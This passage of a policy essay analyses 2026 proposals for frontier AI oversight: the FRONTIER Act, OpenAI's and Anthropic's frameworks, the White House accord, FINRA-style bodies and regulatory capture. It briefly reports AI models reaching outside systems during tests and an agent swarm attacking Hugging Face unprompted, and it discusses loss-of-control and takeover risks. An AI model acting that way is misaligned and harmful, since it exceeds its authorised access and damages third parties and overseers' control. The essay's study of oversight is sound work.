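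Developers would have to test their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). They would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, secure unreleased model weights, and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois law already requires most of this.

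The main addition is a compulsory government test of the most capable models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the test once it had enough staff and computing power, and would recommend safeguards. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and it would publish the findings and explain its response. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to protect frequent, gradual releases and to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper".

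The deadline rule is the weakest part of the plan. An agency is most likely to run late when several models arrive at once or when one is unusually hard to assess. In the second case, the delay is a reason for caution. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. It also points out that a developer could publish a warning from CAISI and release the model anyway. Bad publicity and later lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, even if they may deter a company from selling a faulty product.

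The industry would have its greatest influence over measurement. CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supplied. No agreed measures exist, so someone has to invent them. But whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so the institute wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep final control of the text. The institute also questions the need for private auditors when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to inspect directly. Anthropic's own framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block a release.

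### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI, voluntary at first and mandatory later. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation with considerable regulatory power. It writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects more than 3,000 firms and fines those that break the rules. It can also expel firms. Nearly every company that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Members' fees fund most of its work. The arrangement is a form of delegated oversight, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

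A similar body might suit AI. It could pay more than a government agency and revise technical standards faster than Congress can amend a statute. Its members would have some reason to want it to work, because a disaster at one company would probably lead to stricter laws for all of them.

But the voluntary stage can last for decades. Congress authorised self-regulating associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began the next year with voluntary membership. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all firms until 1983. If legislators wanted an AI body to move faster, they would need to decide at the start when the compulsory stage would begin.

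FINRA also answers to the SEC, and no American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI. CAISI cannot write binding rules. Because FINRA has thousands of members, it can expel one without endangering its budget. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, losing one would remove a fifth of its income. Even with these advantages, FINRA failed to act on warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion Ponzi scheme, as its own review found in 2009.

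The Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If a private body could shut an AI developer out of the market, a public agency would probably need to have the final say.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would combine private inspection with public supervision. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It included incident reporting and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. In July Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed it in September. The bill had not become law by early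 December and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
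| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The middle tier closely follows Illinois, down to the developer's right to restrict the auditor's note-taking. The top tier is new. Its verifiers need a licence from the Commerce Department, which must first find that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. They judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the developer followed it. This deals with a weakness of the Illinois law, under which a company with lax thresholds could apparently pass. The verifier sends its report to the department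 and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't redact the government's copy.

The developer still chooses the verifier, but the bill gives the verifier a reason to report problems. A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer failed to fix it adequately. Nobody can sue a verifier over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct. That may draw cautious firms into the market, but it also means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence.

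The bill oddly defines safeguards as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promises $100 billion in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that loss. The model would pass without the safeguard, even though a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. The verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, so NetChoice's complaint about vague standards would be fair here.

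The bill, which OpenAI endorsed, goes further than the company's June blueprint by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model on those grounds.

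Developers would get preemption in return. States could no longer impose new duties on them concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also sue under the federal Act for up to $1 million for each day of a violation, which is more than their own laws allow.

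The bill sets no start date for preemption, so it would presumably take effect on enactment. But developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the top tier's assessments would start even later. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's blueprint could create a similar gap. California's law, which is already in force, might stop binding developers a year before its federal replacement began. The word "new" in the preemption clause may protect existing state laws, but the bill does not define it. Congress could easily close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply.

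### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is much weaker. The executives were the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

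1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
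4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved, including the outside auditor, and to make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually. The accord creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

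By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as the government's response to a run of safety failures. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

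The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start without settled criteria, since the companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

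The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise, but this remedy is slow and uncertain. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force separately told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

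The accord also does not define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would profit from such rules. They are probably right about the competition, though, because without a minimum standard a developer can pick the cheapest or friendliest firm.

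### Whether voluntary schemes forestall stricter law

Critics suspect that companies offer voluntary schemes to avoid stricter laws. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper about industrial pollution. People who want a stricter law have to spend money and effort organising and lobbying for it. An industry that knows this can first improve its conduct just enough that the law is no longer worth lobbying for.

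In simplified form, let $B(v)$ be the public's benefit from the voluntary standard, $B(m)$ its benefit from the mandate it could win, and $K$ the cost of winning it. The public lobbies only if

$$B(m) - B(v) > K$$

Suppose the mandate is worth 100 to the public and lobbying for it costs 30. If the industry does nothing, the public gains 70 by lobbying. If the industry offers a voluntary standard worth 70, the mandate would add only 30, which is no more than the cost of lobbying, so the public has no reason to lobby. If lobbying cost only 10, the industry would have to offer a standard worth 90. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that firms did more where they faced a greater threat of regulation.

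In this model, a voluntary deal can leave everyone at least as well off. In the example, the public ends up with 70 either way and the industry saves money. But this depends on the public being able to see what it is getting and on firms keeping their promises. A factory that installs a filter has already spent the money, and inspectors can measure its emissions. An AI company, by contrast, can quietly shrink its safety team once legislators lose interest, and under the accord outsiders might never find out, because the auditor reports to the board. Such a promise could end the pressure for a law while delivering much less than the public expected.

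Preemption makes the problem worse because it raises $K$. Supporters of audits in Illinois had to persuade one state legislature. If federal law barred state rules, they would have to persuade Congress, and the industry could satisfy them by conceding less. That is a good reason not to accept preemption in exchange for a voluntary scheme, though a strong federal law might be worth it.

The timing of the accord fits the theory, since the companies made their promises after a series of incidents strengthened the case for regulation. But companies sincerely alarmed by the incidents might have done the same. The model also treats an industry as a single actor that dislikes mandates, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois bill months before they signed the accord.

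Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that such schemes can become law, and this has already happened with AI. Leading developers made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and a larger group promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The state laws then made such frameworks compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Brokers' self-regulation also eventually became compulsory, while self-regulation has a mixed record in the nuclear and chemical industries.

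Voluntary audits could also weaken the arguments against compulsory ones. If six large companies hire auditors by the end of December, trade groups will find it harder to argue that there is no credible market for frontier-safety audits. Legislators could also copy the auditors' methods, but only if the companies publish them, which the accord does not require. A voluntary scheme with public reports and a fixed date for becoming law would be hard to use as a delaying tactic, but the accord has neither.

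### The antitrust obstacle

Joint safety commitments carry a legal risk because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors about what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

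The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Setting standards privately is riskier. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to a maker of steel pipe for electrical wiring, which had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used electrical code. An AI standards body could face a similar suit if it told members to delay a model, or adopted a test that only its largest members could pass.

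Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the accord's signatories took on some of this risk by promising to meet and write standards together. The President's signature may not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil prices that officials' tacit approval did not make an agreement legal. Even so, most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed the idea of guidance from regulators.

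A statute would remove most of the difficulty, because developers need no agreement with one another if the law orders each of them to hire an auditor. The Supreme Court has also exempted some conduct that the SEC supervises from antitrust law, including, in 1975, the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates. A FINRA-style body for AI would therefore face less legal risk once it was compulsory and publicly supervised than while it was voluntary, which gives companies that want joint standards their own reason to ask for a law.

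## The case for binding audits and a public power to stop a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model despite a government warning about it. The White House accord leaves the same choice to the company. Others want compulsory outside checks and a public authority that can block a dangerous release. Anthropic is the most prominent company to take this view, and many legislators, academics and civil-society groups share at least part of it.

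### Why voluntary checks may be too few

The case for binding audits and a public power to stop a release comes from the economics of market failure. Developers know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and a company that slows down to be careful loses ground to competitors. If all this is true, developers will run fewer safety checks and let in fewer inspectors than the public would want.

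Developers hold information that outsiders lack. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to models and given them very little time to test.

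Companies may disclose private information even without a law, though. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this can happen. The company with the safest product publishes its test results, the next safest then has to publish so that buyers don't mistake its product for the worst, and eventually buyers assume that any company that hasn't published has poor results. But this works only if buyers care about the results and can check them. A business that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, and it could not verify a seller's claim that its assistant is safer.

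A more serious doubt is whether the developers themselves know how dangerous their models are. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, warns that a major risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never try, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. An audit that gives outsiders access to what the company knows may still miss such a risk.

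The claim about outsiders is easier to accept. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei has since warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shavell's argument implies that the threat of lawsuits only weakly deters a company from risking losses larger than it could pay.

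Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model the effect of competition as a race between two companies for a prize worth $B$. A careful company needs $W$ years to finish. A careless one works $s$ times as fast, but with probability $r$ it causes a disaster and gets nothing. In simplified form, with no inspectors and no direct cost for safety work, two careful companies each earn an average of $B/2W$ a year, because each has an even chance of winning. A careless company that races a careful one always finishes first, and earns $(1-r)sB/W$. Carelessness therefore pays if

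$$(1-r)\,s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If skipping safety work doubles a company's speed, the company gains by skipping it whenever the risk of disaster is below 75 percent. But once the risk passes 50 percent, both companies do worse if both skip it than if neither does. Between 50 and 75 percent, each company therefore has a reason to skip safety work, even though this leaves both worse off.

These risks are extremely high, but this version counts only the companies' own losses. Suppose a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize. Society would then be better off with two careful companies at any risk above 5 percent, but each company would still gain from being careless at any risk up to 75 percent.

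Real competition is probably less harsh. Some safety work improves the product, since customers don't want agents that ignore instructions. Companies also sometimes accept more scrutiny than the law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access to the company and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Kalkar and colleagues attribute both commitments to public and political pressure. Either company could withdraw its offer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, concludes that voluntary governance produces "a floor that binds only the signatories".

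So there will probably be too few voluntary checks, though that doesn't mean every compulsory check would do more good than harm. Bova and colleagues found that if the risk is low and safety work slows companies a lot, regulation holds back development that would have left society better off. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from frontier AI or of how much safety work slows the companies building it.

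Private information is mainly a reason for audits. The case for a power to block releases depends more on competition and harm to outsiders. A company that knows its model is dangerous may release it anyway if rivals are close behind and other people would bear most of the damage.

### Why Amodei changed his position

Anthropic used to ask for much less, and spent 2025 supporting disclosure laws. Amodei explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had seen this with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent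 of the compliance work. Disclosure would instead provide evidence for a more precise law later.

Amodei thinks this evidence now exists. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He concludes that disclosure is no longer enough, because the public can learn that a model is dangerous without anyone having the power to stop it.

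The evidence is strong for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, Amodei was still predicting in June that the risks "may soon follow". In the same essay, he expected serious risks from autonomous AI not long after that, and the attack on Hugging Face came the next month. In September, he cited that attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI when he called for the industry to slow down.

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That comparison suggests a stricter system than the one Anthropic proposes. A manufacturer cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the FAA has approved the design, whereas Anthropic's plan would let a developer release a model without permission unless the government intervened. The FAA also relies on standards that engineers have refined over decades of accident investigations, and AI has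 no comparable standards.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside the essay, sets out the details. The rules would apply to a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is the same as the EU's and lower than the American one.

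The framework covers four risks:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse.

A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, test results for significant new models, and a report on its overall risks every six months. It would also have to certify each year that it had followed its framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect its model weights from theft. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, so a large company could not treat them as a minor expense, as it could with the Illinois penalties.

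Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would do more than an Illinois auditor, who mainly checks whether a company has kept its commitments. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the developer's most capable models, question the company, and publish its own view of the danger. It could also publish criticism of the report or of the company's conduct during the review, as long as it revealed no confidential information. However, the framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a model's release, so a dangerous model could reach the public first.

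The framework offers lawmakers several ways to "block or deter" releases. In the main version, a government agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

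The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

Under one suggested safeguard, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists thought a model was dangerous but the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed, the agency would have no grounds to stop it. The choice of evaluator is therefore important. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that evaluators be paid from a common industry fund.

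### Regulatory markets

Amodei would accept either a public agency or government-authorised private organisations as the evaluator. The second option draws on the idea of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published in 2019. They develop it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Hadfield and Clark see two problems with existing approaches. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry has the skill, but if companies or private standards bodies write the rules, they also make choices about safety and fairness that elected governments should make. In the regulatory market Hadfield and Clark propose, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators work out how to achieve it and apply for a licence. Companies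 must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. These regulators could write rules, monitor companies and collect fines, which makes this a stronger form of delegated oversight than an annual audit.

One of their examples is testing frontier models for their usefulness to bioterrorists:

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
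2. An expert group licenses testers whose methods give high confidence that attackers could not use a model to make certain dangerous toxins more easily.
3. Developers choose among the licensed testers.
4. The expert group keeps reviewing the testers' work and raises its requirements as methods improve.

Hadfield and Clark expect that competition will draw engineers and investment into better testing, which governments have struggled to produce themselves. A tester could also hold licences from several countries, so one inspection might satisfy several governments.

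The main weakness is that private regulators might compete by being lenient. A developer would prefer a cheap tester that found few problems, and a strict one could lose its clients. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might help companies cheat. They propose that the government check results and suspend or revoke the licences of lax regulators. Competitors would also have a reason to report one another. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings against delegating inspection without supervising it.

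Bova and colleagues show that a government can discourage thorough testing if it rewards private regulators only for catching unsafe companies. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator 1 more than it earns in fees, and the government pays a bounty of 3 for each unsafe company it catches. If companies can see that the regulator is competent, they behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It then has a reason to stop testing properly. They recommend paying the 3 every time unless the regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A competent regulator then earns 2, while a lax one risks earning nothing. The FRONTIER Act applies a similar idea by taking away the licence of a verifier that missed inadequate safeguards.

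Both remedies require the government to find out when a private regulator has failed. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by counting crashes. It is much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, because a tester that prevented a pandemic would have the same record as one that was lucky. The licensing group would have to judge the tester's methods directly, which takes much of the technical skill that governments lack.

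Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support a competitive market. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three would not be enough, and five is not many more. Assigning clients at random would reduce the pressure to be lenient, but it would also weaken the competition that was supposed to encourage better methods.

### Supporters outside the industry

Some lawmakers wanted stronger powers before Anthropic did. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it. Connecticut took a softer approach in May 2026 with a pilot programme that allows for up to five approved organisations, which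 companies can choose to hire to assess their AI systems.

The public seems broadly sympathetic. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development. This result doesn't show what kind of audit people want, or whether they would let an official block a release.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Most were academics, though some had industry ties. The Center for Democracy and Technology is more cautious about outside assessment and has published eight conditions for making it effective.

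Kalkar and colleagues want stronger institutions for independent evaluation, but object to designing them around catastrophic risk. They think this focus lets developers set the agenda, because it leaves out more common harms, such as a hiring system that treats applicants unfairly. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they have some stake in the outcome. They want inspected companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Legislators could adopt that change without settling which harms to cover.

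### The case for a public inspectorate

When Amodei proposed in September to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, he cited bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on banking regulation, told CNBC that the two were fundamentally different, according to 凤凰网科技. Government examiners work inside large American banks and can see their internal systems. They can also order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management, and in extreme cases they can close it. Amodei's private evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thought they would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their advice.

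A public inspectorate would have no clients to lose, so developers could not shop around for a friendlier one. Its staff could use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and Congress could give it legal powers that would be hard to entrust to a private firm. A small agency could inspect five companies, so the Institute for Security and Technology's point about numbers also applies. Some of the groundwork already exists. Anthropic submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation before release, and its framework says a government evaluator could eventually replace private ones.

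The practical problem is staffing, because frontier developers pay far more than government agencies do. Hadfield and Clark also doubt that public employees would have the incentives or support to invent new testing methods. Public inspection has had other problems in banking, where Hill acknowledges that supervisors have missed major failures, been accused of being too close to the banks, and imposed costs that large firms can absorb more easily than small ones.

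A mixed system seems better than either extreme. Private specialists could develop the tests and do much of the work, while public inspectors checked that work and decided whether to intervene. This would still require a competent agency, but not one that could do everything itself.

### Whether officials would abuse the power

A government that can stop dangerous models could also use that power to punish companies it dislikes. An official could hold up one company's release while letting a rival's go ahead, or demand political favours in return for approval. There are precedents in other licensed industries. In September 1972 President Nixon was recorded saying that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of his associates had challenged the renewals of the company's two Florida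 stations. The company kept the licences after a costly legal fight.

Anthropic suggests three main protections that would make it harder to invent a pretext for blocking a model. The agency would have to ask a court to impose a penalty, and could act only on the listed violations. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, with a quick route to judicial review.

These limits would also make it harder to stop a dangerous release. A court case takes time, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Anthropic's proposal to allow a temporary emergency order, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it, seems a reasonable compromise. The ban on using the government's own risk assessments is harder to defend, because it leaves the decisive judgement with an evaluator whom the developer may have chosen. Congress could instead let government scientists provide evidence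 and require a judge to review it.

Courts would be less help if officials abused the power by not using it. An agency could ignore problems with a favoured company's model, and outsiders might never see the evidence they would need to complain. Publishing evaluation reports would help, as would requiring the agency to explain in writing why it did not act on an unfavourable report.

### Whether Anthropic is serving its own interests

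Critics have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety fears to promote rules that would shield them from competition and legal liability. Some also accuse Anthropic of conflicts of interest involving the evaluators it recommends. The company already pays for much of the testing and reporting in its framework, so a law would impose new costs mainly on rivals that do less.

Some parts of the framework do not suit Anthropic, however. Compliance would give developers no protection from lawsuits, and fines would grow with their revenue. The company also said that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. A company that wanted only to escape state regulation would have had little reason to set that condition.

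Anthropic's later lobbying gives critics a better argument. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this and said the bill represented the proposals in its framework. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block it, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as long seen as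 safety-minded but now on the defensive.

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" could prevent the government from acting in time. If a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, they might need a year to do it, and a judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent on the day of release. By the time the risk was imminent, the model might have spread too widely to withdraw. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government act on a "significant risk" of catastrophe instead.

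Anthropic can fairly reply that the framework always allowed for a lighter start and that a narrow power is better than none. But a bill this narrow would probably not meet the company's own condition for overriding state laws.

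## Whether certification would protect the largest companies

Critics were accusing Anthropic of seeking rules for its own benefit long before its draft bill leaked. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is bent to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it. Sacks meant that Anthropic wanted safety rules that it could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not.

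If Sacks is right, compulsory audits and certificates could make the AI industry less competitive without making it much safer. Other critics think nearly the opposite, that AI companies talk about safety to escape binding rules.

### Who makes the accusation

The charge predates Sacks's post. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. That October Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and a defender of open models, also called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

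Sacks predicted in August that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. (DMVs are the state offices that issue American driving licences.) In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also objected to any approval process that would supersede product liability.

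As a venture capitalist, Sacks shares a16z's interest in protecting startups. Joe Lonsdale's interests are more mixed. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he has invested in Anthropic but warned that the rules it and OpenAI were promoting could produce an oligopoly. His criticism is harder to dismiss because a barrier against new competitors would presumably make his stake more valuable.

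Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the American developers are warning about danger just as cheap Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

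### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $1, which isn't worth the trouble of writing to a senator, while each company gains $20 million, enough to pay for a large lobbying team. A customer who did campaign would do all the work, and nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

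George Stigler turned this into a theory of regulation in 1971. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. In return it may get subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or limits on substitute products, such as those butter producers wanted on margarine. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

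*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists ordinary ways this can happen without bribery, including regulators' dependence on industry expertise and the movement of staff between agencies and companies.

Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that politicians also need the votes of people who pay the industry's prices. Let $p$ be the price a regulator allows and $\pi(p)$ the industry's profit at that price. Political support $M$ falls when the price rises and grows when the industry's profit does. The regulator chooses the price that maximises $M(p, \pi(p))$, which means that

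$$\pi'(p) = -\frac{M_p}{M_\pi} > 0$$

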